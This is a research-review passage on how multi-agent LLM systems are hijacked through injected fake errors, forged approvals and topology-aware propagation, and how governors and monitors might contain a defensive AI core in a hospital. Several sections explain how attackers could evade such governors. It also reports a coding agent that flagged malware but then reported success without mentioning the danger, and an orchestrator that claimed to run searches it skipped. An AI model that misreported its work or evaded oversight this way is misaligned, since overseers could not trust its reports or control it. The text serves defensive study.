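*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes control-flow hijacking, an attack in which hostile content changes which agent the system calls next and what that agent does, although the attacker controls none of the agents. In the simplest example, a user asks the system to read a file. The file contains a fake error message stating that the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent passes this message on as its result, and the orchestrator tells a code-running agent to run the file,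 which gives the attacker control of the computer.

The researchers tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for building such systems. They ran all three with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and also ran AutoGen and MetaGPT with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the main test, a web page led the system to download and run a hostile program. The researchers tried three styles of fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. Averaged over models, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. With individual models, the success rate ranged from 2% to 100%. Three standard prompt-injection texts succeeded in 0% or 1% of runs.

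A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests gave little protection. Systems running GPT-4o never complied when a user openly asked for the hostile program, but the hijacking attack succeeded against them in 58% to 90% of runs. In some Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it. The agent then reported success without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator ordered it to run the program.

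Triedman and colleagues explain this as a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Each agent checks only its own step, so none recognizes the request as a dangerous one from an outsider. The file reader encounters what looks like an error, the orchestrator's job is to work around errors, and the code runner receives an order from the orchestrator, as usual.

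However, the hijacking text differed from the standard prompt injections in two ways. It passed through several agents, and it was a plausible explanation that fitted the task, whereas the standard texts were generic. The AIOps results suggest that wording alone could account for much of the gap. Studies in this field often fail to isolate the effect of using several agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, examined 21 evaluations of failures that might also occur with a single agent, and found that only six ran the single-agent comparison.

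### Results on newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2024, so its percentages are out of date. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested eight much newer orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. In each of 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator had four subagents, one with a harmful private goal and three that worked for the user. The orchestrator could make changes only through a subagent, much as a core acts through its edge agents.

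When another subagent contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average. Under the coding tool OpenCode, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92.0% for Kimi-K3. These figures cover only 760 of the 27,826 runs, those in which the harmful subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. Acting on the advice also didn't always lead to harm, and Kimi-K3 had the lowest final harm score of the eight models under OpenCode. The results show that orchestrators often fail to use a warning they have already received, but not that newer models are easier to hijack than older ones.

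When all four subagents replied and the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came after the first action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the system repaired the harm in only 3.9% of cases. A defensive core should therefore check a report before issuing the order, although a check that takes several minutes would remove much of the benefit of automatic containment.

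### How connections block or carry an attack

A misled agent is dangerous only if its output reaches an agent that can do harm. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that two existing attacks succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts against single agents. Against three multi-agent frameworks, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL, the same attacks never led to a harmful action such as deleting a file. In LangManus, a malicious pop-up could mislead the web-browsing agent, but that agent couldn't delete files and nothing made the other agents pass on the pop-up's command.

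The researchers then designed an attack that follows the connections between agents. The attacker sends harmless-looking questions to the system's public interface and works out from the answers which agents exist and which exchange messages. The attacker then chooses a path from an exposed agent to a powerful one and writes a text that looks to each agent on the path like a normal subtask to pass on. In LangManus, the text went from the browsing agent to a supervisor, then to a planner, and then to the file manager, which deleted the target file. The attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts on the three frameworks, across five patterns of connection, and in 85% of attempts on two real applications.

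To choose the path, the attacker uses a simple model of how contamination spreads, in which each agent has a contamination level between 0 and 1. In every round, the model averages the levels of the agents that send it messages and raises the average to a power p greater than 1, which weakens faint signals. The result is the share of the agent's remaining clean part that becomes contaminated. With p = 1.4, the value in the paper's illustration, an agent that listens only to one fully contaminated source becomes fully contaminated in one round. If it listens to four sources and only one is contaminated, its level is 0.25^1.4, or 14%, after one round and 54% after five, if nothing else changes.

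A defensive core doesn't average its telemetry as this model does, because a single severe alert may be the only sign of a real attack. With averaging, one captured agent among 10,000 would contaminate the core by only about 0.00025% per round. The more readily the core acts on a single alert, the less the other 9,999 agents protect it from the captured one.

Attacking a defensive core is also simpler in some ways. An outsider usually can't query the core and read its answers, but may not need to, because every edge agent reports to the core and the core can command every edge agent. Any two machines are therefore only two steps apart.

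*ResMAS* (2026) found that systems with more agents and more links between them coped better with random failures, but a deliberate attack can use the same links to spread. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) adds that shared memory makes an attack much harder to reverse, because the false information stays there after the original message is gone.

Liang and colleagues propose a defence called T-Guard, which adjusts how far agents trust one another and contains contamination along the connections between them. Their prototype blocked 94.8% of the spread in preliminary tests. The result is promising, but T-Guard is still a conceptual design, and the team tested it against an attack they had designed themselves.

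### A core that accepts a single answer

An attacker needs to capture only one agent if the core acts on one agent's answer without checking it. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in 147 recorded runs of agents answering research questions and repairing software, and found it in 78 (53.1%). No attacker was involved in these failures, so the figure may indicate how often an attacker could find an opening, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

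It is a rough measure even of openings. Some of the traces came from a system with only one agent, which had no other agent's answer to accept. In the paper's example, an orchestrator planned four searches, ran none and answered from what it claimed to know. The orchestrator failed to check, but it had not accepted a subagent's answer.

In a separate experiment, the researchers attacked a system of ten agents. They inserted false plans and fake approvals from the review agents, and the orchestrator accepted them without checking in 79% to 83% of runs, depending on the model (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5). Across all the attacks the researchers tried, the system recovered in at most 22% of cases, even though it included a reviewer, a critic and a validator.

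Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the system's structure and that changing the model makes little difference. Their experiment can't fully support this, because every run used the same structure. Mao and colleagues found large differences between models, and also between the tools that connected the same model to its subagents. Their results suggest that a buyer should consider both the model and the tools that connect it to its subagents.

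### What each defence observes, trusts and repairs

Yang and colleagues compare defences partly by what each one observes, what it must trust and what it can repair after an attack succeeds. The table summarises their findings for four groups of defences.

| Defence | What it observes | What it has to trust | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on identity and authority | Who sent a message, and what they may ask for | Genuine identities, and a record of the original request that survives each handover | Authority that an agent has already passed on |
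| Trust scores and limits on connections | How agents have behaved and whom they influence | Assumptions about who belongs to the system and how many members are faulty | False evidence the system has already accepted |
| Detection and removal of suspect agents | Messages, behaviour and patterns of contact | Complete and accurate telemetry | Changes that other agents have already made |
| Control of information flows | Where data came from and where it goes | That all important data passes through the checkpoints | Copies and summaries that have lost their link to the source |

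Detecting a captured agent is difficult because the telemetry used to detect it may come from that same agent. Stopping the attack also does not undo its effects. If the hospital's core isolates twelve machines because of a false report, removing the agent that sent it leaves all twelve offline. The core must therefore record which reports led to each order, so that staff can find and cancel every order that relied on the captured agent.

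### Source labels and fixed report formats

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes a method that labels each message from another agent with its source before a language model responds to it. According to the survey, this labeling significantly reduces the spread of injected instructions.

A label that only proves the sender's identity can increase harm. Mao and colleagues tested a defence that kept subagents' identities visible and verified them. With the one orchestrator model they tried, final harm rose under all three tools, though only very slightly under one. Hiding the identities helped more consistently. Verification probably increased harm because it makes advice more credible without making it more accurate.

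The hospital's core can't hide where a report came from, because it has to know which machine may be infected. But the report's label can distinguish what the agent measured from what it copied. If the email agent reports that a payroll server is infected based on the text of an outside email, the label should show that source so the core can treat the report as a claim to investigate.

The other safeguard is to keep data separate from instructions. Bappy and colleagues describe two sets of text, one from outside sources and one from the system's operators, that should never overlap. A language model reads both as one stream of text, so the system has to separate them before the model receives them. In the hospital, edge agents could send only fixed fields, such as a file's fingerprint, a count of connections and an error code from a set list, with no field for a suggested remedy.

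Error messages also need fixed fields. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the content that agents produce from the status reports that guide what the system does next, and their attack worked through the status reports. If the core receives only a code for "file unreadable", an attacker can't insert a fake explanation for it to follow. But a compromised agent can still put false values in fixed fields. For example, it can report, in the correct format, 400 attempted connections that a healthy neighbour never made.

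### Which cross-check catches the false report

Suppose an attacker captures the agent on a ward computer in the hospital. The agent reports that twelve neighbouring devices are infected and repeatedly trying to break into its machine. The core would normally isolate all twelve. The following sources could help it check the report first.

| Source | What it shows if the report is false | How it might mislead the core |
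|---|---|---|
| The twelve neighbours' own agents | No infection | Real malware might also make them report no infection |
| Other computers on the ward | No break-in attempts | A real attack might target only one computer |
| The network switch that connects the ward | No unusual traffic from the neighbours to the reporting computer | The attacker might send traffic under the neighbours' addresses |
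| The switch's record of physical sockets | Any such traffic entered through the reporting computer's own socket | The attacker might also control the switch or a neighbour |

The switch is the best source because the captured agent can't write the switch's records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the core initially gives the report a 50% chance of being true. If real malware would make a neighbour's agent appear healthy 60% of the time, a clean report from that neighbour lowers the probability of infection only from 50% to 37.5% (0.6 ÷ 1.6). If the switch would miss a real attack only 5% of the time, a lack of unusual traffic in its records lowers the probability from 50% to 4.8% (0.05 ÷ 1.05). The independent source is therefore stronger evidence than a clean report from a suspect machine. Clean reports from all twelve neighbours may add little to one, since malware that can make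 one agent appear healthy can probably do the same to the others.

The switch check is weakest for the medication server. Every ward computer exchanges encrypted traffic with it all day, so the switch would confirm the contact but might not detect whether the traffic was hostile. The other computers are a better check here, because if the server were attacking the machines that connect to it, hundreds of them on other wards would probably detect something. If only one ward reports an attack, the core should investigate the server rather than isolate it.

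The captured agent could also report something that no other sensor can observe, such as a malicious file on a neighbour's disk. The core should give this report little weight, because an edge agent normally cannot read another machine's disk. A useful rule is to accept an agent's report as direct evidence only about its own machine and the connections that reach it.

Before language models, security researchers were already studying false reports from captured sensors. In *Towards Trust-aware Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, Vasilomanolakis, Habib and colleagues review systems in which sensors share alerts. One system rates an alert by how much the relevant sensors agree and in how many parts of the network they detected the event. When its designers mixed reliable and unreliable sensors in every part of a simulated network of 500 sensors, the agreement score for genuine events, on a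 scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.73, and the score for false events fell from −0.31 to −0.71.

Evidence is mixed on whether groups of language-model agents can correct false reports by discussion. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven agents still solved school arithmetic problems when six of the seven were malicious. In *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used problems from the same collection, two of five agents colluded by endorsing each other's wrong answers and misled the group in 41% to 46% of cases. Both tests are easier than the core's task, because any agent can solve an arithmetic problem again, but a core can't work out by reasoning alone whether a ward computer is infected.

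The checker should also differ from the agent it checks. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the orchestrator still preferred the harmful answer in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a subagent of the same model family, but in only 3.3% after a correction from one of a different family. This is another reason for the hospital to compare the edge agent with a network switch rather than a second copy of the same software.

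### How removal can harm honest agents

When a cross-check exposes a false report, the core's natural response is to remove the agent that sent it, either by ignoring its reports or by isolating its machine. Microsoft has already automated isolation for devices that appear compromised. An attacker can exploit either response by making an honest agent look compromised, so that the core removes it.

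The twelve accused neighbours are the simplest example. If the core acts on the captured agent's reports, it isolates the honest machines and keeps the captured one as its main source of information about the ward. An attacker could also send an honest agent real but harmless break-in attempts that no other sensor detects. The agent accurately reports an attack, the cross-check finds no support, and the core marks the agent as unreliable. The attacker could then launch a harmful attack on that agent's machine, whose alerts the core now ignores.

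Tao and colleagues tested a related attack they call targeted suppression. Several malicious agents repeatedly question one honest agent, whether or not it is right, until the group discounts it. With two malicious agents out of five, groups gave wrong answers in 43% to 51% of cases on average, depending on the model.

Their defence, GroupGuard, checks for three signs occurring together: an unusual number of challenges to one agent, a sudden fall in the support it receives, and challenges that come mostly from a few sources. It then investigates the sources of the challenges rather than their target. In the hospital, the core should likewise treat twelve accusations from one ward computer as a reason to suspect that computer, and give more weight to accusations from forty unrelated machines.

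Before GroupGuard removes a suspected agent, it asks questions designed to make malicious agents reveal their intentions. It detected colluding agents with up to 88% accuracy, but two-fifths of the agents in its main experiments were malicious. In the hospital, perhaps five agents out of 10,000 are captured. If a detector were right 88% of the time about both captured and honest agents, it would find four or five of the captured ones and wrongly flag about 1,200 honest ones. Automatically removing every flagged agent would do far more damage than five captured agents are likely to do.

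A gentler option is to reduce an agent's influence gradually, as *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) proposes. One of the older systems that Vasilomanolakis and colleagues review calculates a new trust score mainly as a weighted average of the old score and the agent's latest performance. Suppose the old score has a weight of 0.9, and an agent with a perfect score of 1 starts to send false reports, each scored 0. The agent's trust score falls below 0.5 only after seven false reports (0.9^7 = 0.48). With a weight of 0.5, two would be enough, but an honest agent's score would also fall below 0.5 after two mistakes in a row.

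Trust scores also react too late to an attacker who waits. Another system in the same review tests sensors by sending them alerts with known correct ratings. In a simulation, one sensor answered correctly for 50 days and then began to send the most harmful answers it could. Its score dropped rapidly, but only after the false answers had begun. A captured agent that behaves well for as long and then makes one false report could cause twelve machines to be taken offline before its score changes.

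The core should therefore decide separately whether to act on an agent's reports and whether to isolate its machine. It can stop acting on the reports within seconds and with little harm, provided it still shows them to staff in case they are accurate. Isolating the machine should require evidence that the agents reporting it couldn't have produced, such as the network switch's records. If the evidence is unclear, the core can rate-limit an office computer while someone investigates, but it should leave a medication server running until a person has checked it.

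## Limiting what the core can order

A rule that a person must approve any order to isolate the medication server is useful only if the core can't break it. If the rule is a sentence in a language model's prompt, an attacker who misleads the model may also get it to ignore the rule. In a safer design, the core is untrusted and can only propose actions. A small, fixed program called a governor checks each proposal against its rules before the action can take effect.

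The governor applies the same rules to the core's proposals whether the core is faulty, misled or under an attacker's control, so it can limit the damage before anyone has worked out the cause.

### The reference monitor

The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was that a user could write a program to take control of the operating system. The study described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

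Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was off while the operating system ran on the user's behalf. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

A defensive core has a similar gap if its governor checks the core's proposals but not the orders that administrators give at the console. An attacker with a stolen login can then bypass the governor. The Stryker attacker reportedly gave orders as an administrator, so a governor would have helped only if it had checked people's orders too.

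*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It proves that no text a model writes can cause a forbidden action if the checking program is correct, contains no language model and sees every action. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it moves the problem from the model to a program that, unlike the model, people can fully test. The guarantee covers only whether the rules permit an action, so a permitted action can still be the wrong one.

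Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested such a check by giving two small open models 13 office and industrial tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data. Under the strictest monitor, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. All the successful attacks put a false statement in a report the model was allowed to write.

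Stricter checks would have blocked far more of the attacks. Of 33 working variants, a simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27. A basic check of each action's details would have let through 18, and a more careful one 6. The strictest monitor, which limits permissions to what the current task needs, would have let through only one. A hospital that buys a product with a "policy layer" could be getting any of these checks.

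A governor limits the orders the core can give but not the information it can get. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on information for models hosted in the cloud. The model receives only an abstract outline of the local system, and a local gatekeeper checks each step of the plan the model sends back.

### Six permitted proposals and five rules

*Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a governor for networks that carry both urgent and routine traffic, such as a hospital ward's. The core can use fixed rules, a learned policy or a language model, but it can't change the network directly. It can only submit one of six typed intents, which are proposals in a fixed format. Each type has an impact number.

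| Intent | Impact | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0 | Watches traffic without changing it |
| Request approval | 0 | Holds back direct action and asks an operator |
| Roll back | 1 | Returns to the last stable settings that the governor approved |
| Rate-limit | 2 | Slows traffic for a set time, with exemptions for critical traffic |
| Escalate | 3 | Sends traffic to a more powerful system for inspection |
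| Isolate non-critical | 4 | Cuts off devices or traffic that aren't critical, for a set time |

The list includes no intent for wiping a device or installing a patch, so the core can't order either, however badly an attacker misleads it.

The governor accepts a proposal only if it satisfies five rules. The proposal must be one of the six intents with sensible values, so a rate limit of zero fails. It must not restrict traffic on a protected list, which in a ward would include clinical alarms. It must leave enough bandwidth for that protected traffic. A minimum time, the cooldown, must have passed since the last approved action on the same target. The action's impact must be in proportion to the evidence. When the governor rejects a proposal, it reports which rule the proposal broke and may suggest a milder action, so the core can try again.

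For each approved proposal, the governor issues a signed receipt that records the time, the action and a fingerprint of the data behind the decision. A separate program, the compiler, checks the receipt and changes a setting in traffic filters that engineers have already installed in the machine's kernel. The compiler can choose among prepared rate limits and inspection paths but can't add new filtering code. It also writes the receipt to a log that allows additions but no changes.

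In the paper's design, the compiler checks the receipts but only the governor has the secret key. This leaves a gap, because the signature is an HMAC, a code that takes the same key to check as to create. The compiler would have to either hold a copy of the key, which would let it forge receipts, or ask the governor to check each one. A public-key signature would avoid this, because the compiler could check receipts without being able to create them.

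### How the proportionality rule works

The proportionality rule uses two numbers between 0 and 1. Severity, s, estimates how serious the threat is. Uncertainty, u, rises when measurements are old or sources disagree. An action's impact may not exceed

max(1, 4s·c(u)),

where c(u) is 1 as long as u is at most 0.5, and then falls in a straight line to 0 at u = 1. Above 0.5, this means c(u) = 2(1 − u).

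| Severity s | Uncertainty u | c(u) | Limit | Strongest action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.6 | Escalate (3) |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Roll back (1) |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | Isolate non-critical (4) |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | Roll back (1) |

In the first row, the evidence is strong and fairly certain, so the core can have the traffic inspected but can't isolate anything. In the second row, the threat looks just as serious but the sources disagree, and even rate-limiting fails. In the last row, the formula gives 0.8. The rule raises this to its minimum of 1 so that a rollback is always possible.

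Rate-limiting needs s·c(u) to be at least 0.5, and escalation needs 0.75. Isolation needs exactly 1, so the governor allows it only when severity is at its maximum and uncertainty is no higher than 0.5. A severity of 0.99 gives a limit of at most 3.96, below the 4 that isolation requires. This is probably too strict for an infected office laptop, which a hospital would want to isolate well before the evidence reached its maximum. The hospital could give isolation a lower impact number or replace the 4 in the formula with a larger one. The paper doesn't derive these values from data, and it leaves tests of other settings for its cooldown and bandwidth rules to future work.

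The measure of severity is a bigger problem because the prototype calculates it from dropped packets and queues, which are signs of congestion. An intruder who slowly copies patient records causes neither, so severity would stay near 0 and the governor would reject everything stronger than a rollback. A hospital would have to add malware detections and suspicious logins to the severity score, which would give attackers more inputs to falsify.

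### Tests on a small 5G network

The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, connected to a 5G test network at the University of Oulu. Three wireless devices each sent a simulated alarm ten times a second and routine data once a second. The researchers compared four setups: fixed settings with no core, a rule-based core with the governor, the same core without it, and a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) with the governor.

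The governor added almost no delay, making 99% of its decisions within 0.13 milliseconds even during attacks. In half-hour runs without an attack, no set-up lost an alarm, and 99% of alarms arrived within 7.3 milliseconds of their normal spacing. The rule-based core did just as well on these measures without the governor, so the runs show that the governor does little harm, but not that it protects the alarms.

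The language model's run without an attack is better evidence of the governor's value. The model made 473 decisions, but 422 contained no usable proposal. Of the other 51, the governor accepted 13 and rejected 38. It rejected 19 for invalid values or formats, 14 as disproportionate, and five because they would have restricted protected traffic. Nobody was misleading the model, so the governor was catching the model's own mistakes. A stronger model would presumably have made fewer, so the high rejection rate is due as much to the model's weakness as to the governor's checks.

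The researchers then tested three attacks. In the first, they misled the core about the state of the network by blocking alarm reports from two of the three devices, and uncertainty rose to 0.6. The researchers count this as a success for the governor. With uncertainty at 0.6, the limit can't exceed 3.2, which rules out isolation but still allows escalation if severity is high. Severity stayed low in this test, and the team never tried to inflate it, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who fakes an emergency.

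Another attack forces the core to keep switching between policies, so the policy in force rarely suits the current traffic. A test program sent proposals straight to the governor at twice the rate the cooldown allows, and the governor rejected 149 of 300. The rule worked, but any rate limit would reject about half of the proposals sent at twice the permitted rate.

The last attack exploits the gap between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. The gap averaged 2.6 milliseconds and let through about 1,300 bytes, less than one full-size network packet. Ahmad and colleagues call this partial containment, because the governor can limit how often such gaps occur but can't remove them.

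Over all three attacks, the governor accepted 86.9% of the rule-based core's 1,223 proposals and 48.0% of the language model's 344. In the switching attack it rejected 149 proposals from each, which is a much larger share of the language model's smaller total. The difference in acceptance rates therefore does not show that the governor controls language models more tightly.

The network was never busy enough to trigger the bandwidth rule, and neither core ever requested approval or a rollback. The test also had only one governor and three devices. In a larger network, several governors would have to share information about recent actions, a problem the researchers leave open.

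### Turning the rules against the hospital

An attacker who can raise severity to 1 while keeping uncertainty low can get non-critical devices isolated. The attacker may not even need to fake measurements. If an intruder floods the hospital's network from a reception computer, the network actually drops packets and queues grow long, so all the sources agree and uncertainty stays low. The governor would still protect the medication server if it is on the protected list, but the core could disconnect hundreds of office computers.

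One remedy is to check whether the evidence is plausible. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor compares each value with a calibrated physical model of the machine and rejects any that don't fit. A hospital's governor could similarly reject a report that a ward computer had sent more data than its network card can carry. This would catch crudely faked reports, but not reports of a real flood of traffic.

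Hiding an attack is easier. If an attacker holds severity down to 0.2, the governor rejects rate-limiting, escalation and isolation, even if the core has correctly recognised the attack from other evidence. If the core has been fooled too, it proposes monitoring, which has an impact of 0 and passes the proportionality rule at any severity. The paper's example of misleading context is an attacker who suppresses the signs of an attack so that the core monitors when it should isolate. The governor doesn't solve this, because it can't add an action that the core failed to propose. The hospital still needs edge agents that block known malware locally, and fixed alarms that reach staff without going through the core.

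The protected list can fail in two ways. If an administrator installs a new medication server and forgets to list it, the governor treats it as non-critical and may allow the core to isolate it. If an intruder takes over a listed device, the core can't restrict it without an explicit exemption. The researchers avoid this second case by assuming that the attacker compromises only non-critical devices, but an intruder in a real hospital would have good reason to look for a protected one.

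The cooldown can also help an attacker. The prototype's half-second cooldown is too short to matter much, but if the hospital set it to ten minutes to prevent repeated disruption, an intruder could provoke a mild rate limit on a machine and then begin the real attack, knowing that the core couldn't isolate that machine for ten minutes. A better rule would let the core tighten a restriction at once but make it wait before loosening one, though devices would then stay restricted for longer after a false alarm.

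Rollback needs care despite its low impact number. It passes the proportionality rule at any severity and is exempt from the rule on protected traffic. An intruder on an isolated machine could stay quiet until the core proposed restoring the earlier settings, and the governor would probably approve the change. Lifting a restriction can do as much harm as imposing one, so a rollback that ends a suspect machine's isolation should require evidence that the machine is clean.

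### PocketAgents: checking proposals against a manifest

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) uses a simpler check. Its "agents" are language-model investigators that work inside the core, not edge agents, and each investigates one kind of attack. An investigator consists of three files: a prompt, a context file with local facts such as which servers normally exchange data, and a manifest. The manifest specifies the actions the investigator may request, the fields its report must contain and how much telemetry it may read.

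When an alert arrives, the investigator searches the telemetry and writes a report. Ordinary code checks that the report has the required fields and that the manifest allows the requested action. The design also requires the target to appear in the telemetry the investigator read, but the prototype checked this only after each run. Without this check during operation, a model could mistakenly block a made-up address. Even with the check, an attacker who can write to the telemetry could put the medication server's address there.

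The researchers tested two investigators on a simulated company network, against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. One looked for infected machines contacting the attacker's server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. In 13 of 18 trials, the system blocked the right connection 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. The attack stayed on one machine, and the attacker stole no files. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

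Four of those five failures came from the format of the report. GPT-4o mini wrote an analysis in ordinary prose three times, and the code rejected it each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports during one investigation but left the report out of its final message, so the code rejected that message too. In the fifth failure, GPT-4o mini wrote a valid report but wrongly declined to confirm the attack. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials.

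The strictness is reasonable because a model may have since abandoned a conclusion it gave in an earlier report. But it also means that a formatting mistake can let an attack run to completion. Before giving up, the system could ask the model once more for a valid report or send the analysis to a person.

The results are weak evidence about safety because no model requested an action outside its manifest, so the most important limit was never tested. The study also leaves out prompt injection and falsified logs. Every trial contained an attack, so the study does not measure how often the system would block harmless traffic when there is no attack. In one trial, a single outside address carried both the company's monitoring data and the attacker's commands, and GPT-5.2 blocked only the port that the attacker was using. This is encouraging, but a manifest that permits "block a connection" would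 also have allowed it to block the wrong port. Barbieri and colleagues note that their system lacks time limits on blocks, exceptions for particular machines and review by several people.

### C-MADF: learning which actions to allow

People write the rules in both of these designs. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system, C-MADF, that learns part of the rules. It uses past telemetry to build a causal model, a map of which events cause which others. For example, if a machine seems to send a burst of traffic but no program is running on it, the report conflicts with the map and may be false.

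The system combines this map with a list of investigation stages written by experts to produce a roadmap of permitted steps. After a first alert, the core may collect evidence but can't go straight to containment. If it is unclear whether a step belongs on the roadmap, the system allows the step but monitors more closely and may call in a person.

Two learned policies then choose among the permitted actions. One earns rewards mainly for stopping threats, and the other for preventing disruption that the evidence doesn't justify. If they disagree too strongly, or if the explanation's quality score is too low, a person makes the decision.

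On CICIoT2023, a public collection of network traffic from internet-connected devices, C-MADF detected 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless records. Three existing detectors wrongly flagged between 8.4% and 11.2%. C-MADF's false-alarm rate rose to 21.2% without the cautious policy and to 59.4% without the causal model. The existing detectors did far better than 59.4% with no causal model, so that figure mainly reflects how heavily the rest of C-MADF depends on its causal model.

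The paper also reports that 99.7% of C-MADF's alarms were correct. Together, these figures imply that the test contained roughly six attack records for every harmless one. In the hospital, almost all activity is harmless. If five of the 10,000 devices were infected and the system judged each device once at the same error rates, it would find about five infected devices and wrongly flag 180 healthy ones. In the test, C-MADF only sorted recorded traffic into attacks and harmless activity and didn't isolate any machines, so the results are evidence about detection more than about the safety of the roadmap.

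Zhang and colleagues prove that if each step has a probability of at most ρ of being one that the true causes wouldn't permit, a sequence of T steps contains at most ρT such errors on average. With ρ = 2% and ten steps, the limit is 0.2 errors. The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of ρ, which an attacker can raise by corrupting the data. They also prove that adding a check can't increase the number of harmful false alarms. This is true of any check that only removes actions, including one that blocks everything, and the result doesn't account for attacks that the check stops the core from containing.

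If a system learns its rules from telemetry, an attacker can slowly change them. An intruder who repeatedly fakes the same sequence of events might teach the system to treat that sequence as normal. The threat model includes some poisoning of past data, but the researchers leave tests against sustained poisoning to future work. They assume that at least one source of telemetry stays honest and that nobody takes over the system itself. They also warn that the two policies may share a blind spot, so that both choose the same wrong action and no person sees it. For the hospital, it is better to have a learned model suggest rules for staff to review than to let it change the rules itself.

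### Reversible actions, time limits and approval

A governor will sometimes approve the wrong action, so it helps if staff can undo what it approves. The hospital could base its rules on how completely staff can reverse each action.

| Action | What staff can restore | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit an office computer | Normal speed, at once | Automatic, ends after an hour |
| Isolate an office computer | The connection, but not the lost working time | Automatic, ends after 30 minutes unless new evidence arrives |
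| Isolate the medication server | The connection, but not care that was delayed | A person approves each time |
| Wipe any device | Only what a backup contains | The core can't propose it |

Time limits cap the harm from a mistake that nobody notices. But an intruder who knows the limit can wait for an isolation to expire, so the core must be able to renew it. If the same captured edge agent can trigger each renewal, it can extend the isolation indefinitely by sending a new false report every 30 minutes. A renewal should require evidence from a different source, and after two or three renewals a person should decide whether to continue the isolation.

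Human approval works best when a governor screens requests first, and it is a poor substitute for one. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who at first catches 90% of harmful requests and becomes less careful as requests pile up. Without a monitor in front of the reviewer, an attacker who controlled the model got a severe action approved in every run. Fatigue explains only part of this, because a reviewer who never tires but has a 10% chance of missing each harmful request still has a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten (1 − 0.9^10).

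Limiting the number of requests helps. When the simulated system automatically refused every request after the first in each task, severe actions fell from 100% to 17.3%. These figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer that nobody has checked against real staff.

The limit is also riskier for a defensive core than for an office assistant, because running out of requests could leave a real attack uncontained rather than an email unsent. An intruder could use up the allowance with fake incidents before the real attack. The hospital could give each ward its own allowance, so that false alarms from one ward don't block requests from another, and call the security team when an allowance runs out.

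In the same simulation, asking a person to approve the most severe actions added nothing once the strictest monitor was in place, because the monitor had already blocked the harmful ones. Reviewing milder, permitted actions after the model had read untrusted data did help, cutting the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of 10. But a defensive core reads untrusted data all day, so the same trigger would send nearly every action to a person. The hospital would need a narrower trigger, such as an action supported only by text from an outsider.

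### Whether the governor is the new single point of failure

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. A governor removes the core's reasoning from that set, but much else remains in it.

| Component | What happens if it fails or an attacker controls it |
|---|---|
| Governor's code | Harmful proposals take effect, or useful ones don't |
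| Protected list and other settings | The core can isolate a critical device that nobody listed |
| Program that calculates severity and uncertainty | The governor applies correct rules to false numbers |
| Compiler that changes the network settings | An attacker can apply any prepared setting without approval |
| Approval system | An attacker can approve proposals in a staff member's name |

Ahmad and colleagues list the governor and the enforcement layer as trusted. They don't list the program that calculates severity and uncertainty as trusted, although the proportionality rule depends on both numbers. That program reads data that attackers can influence, so it is probably the weakest part of the design.

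Other proofs depend on similar conditions. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, proves limits on what an agent can execute. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor, that the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate, that the top-level policy is fixed and that the approval system is trustworthy.

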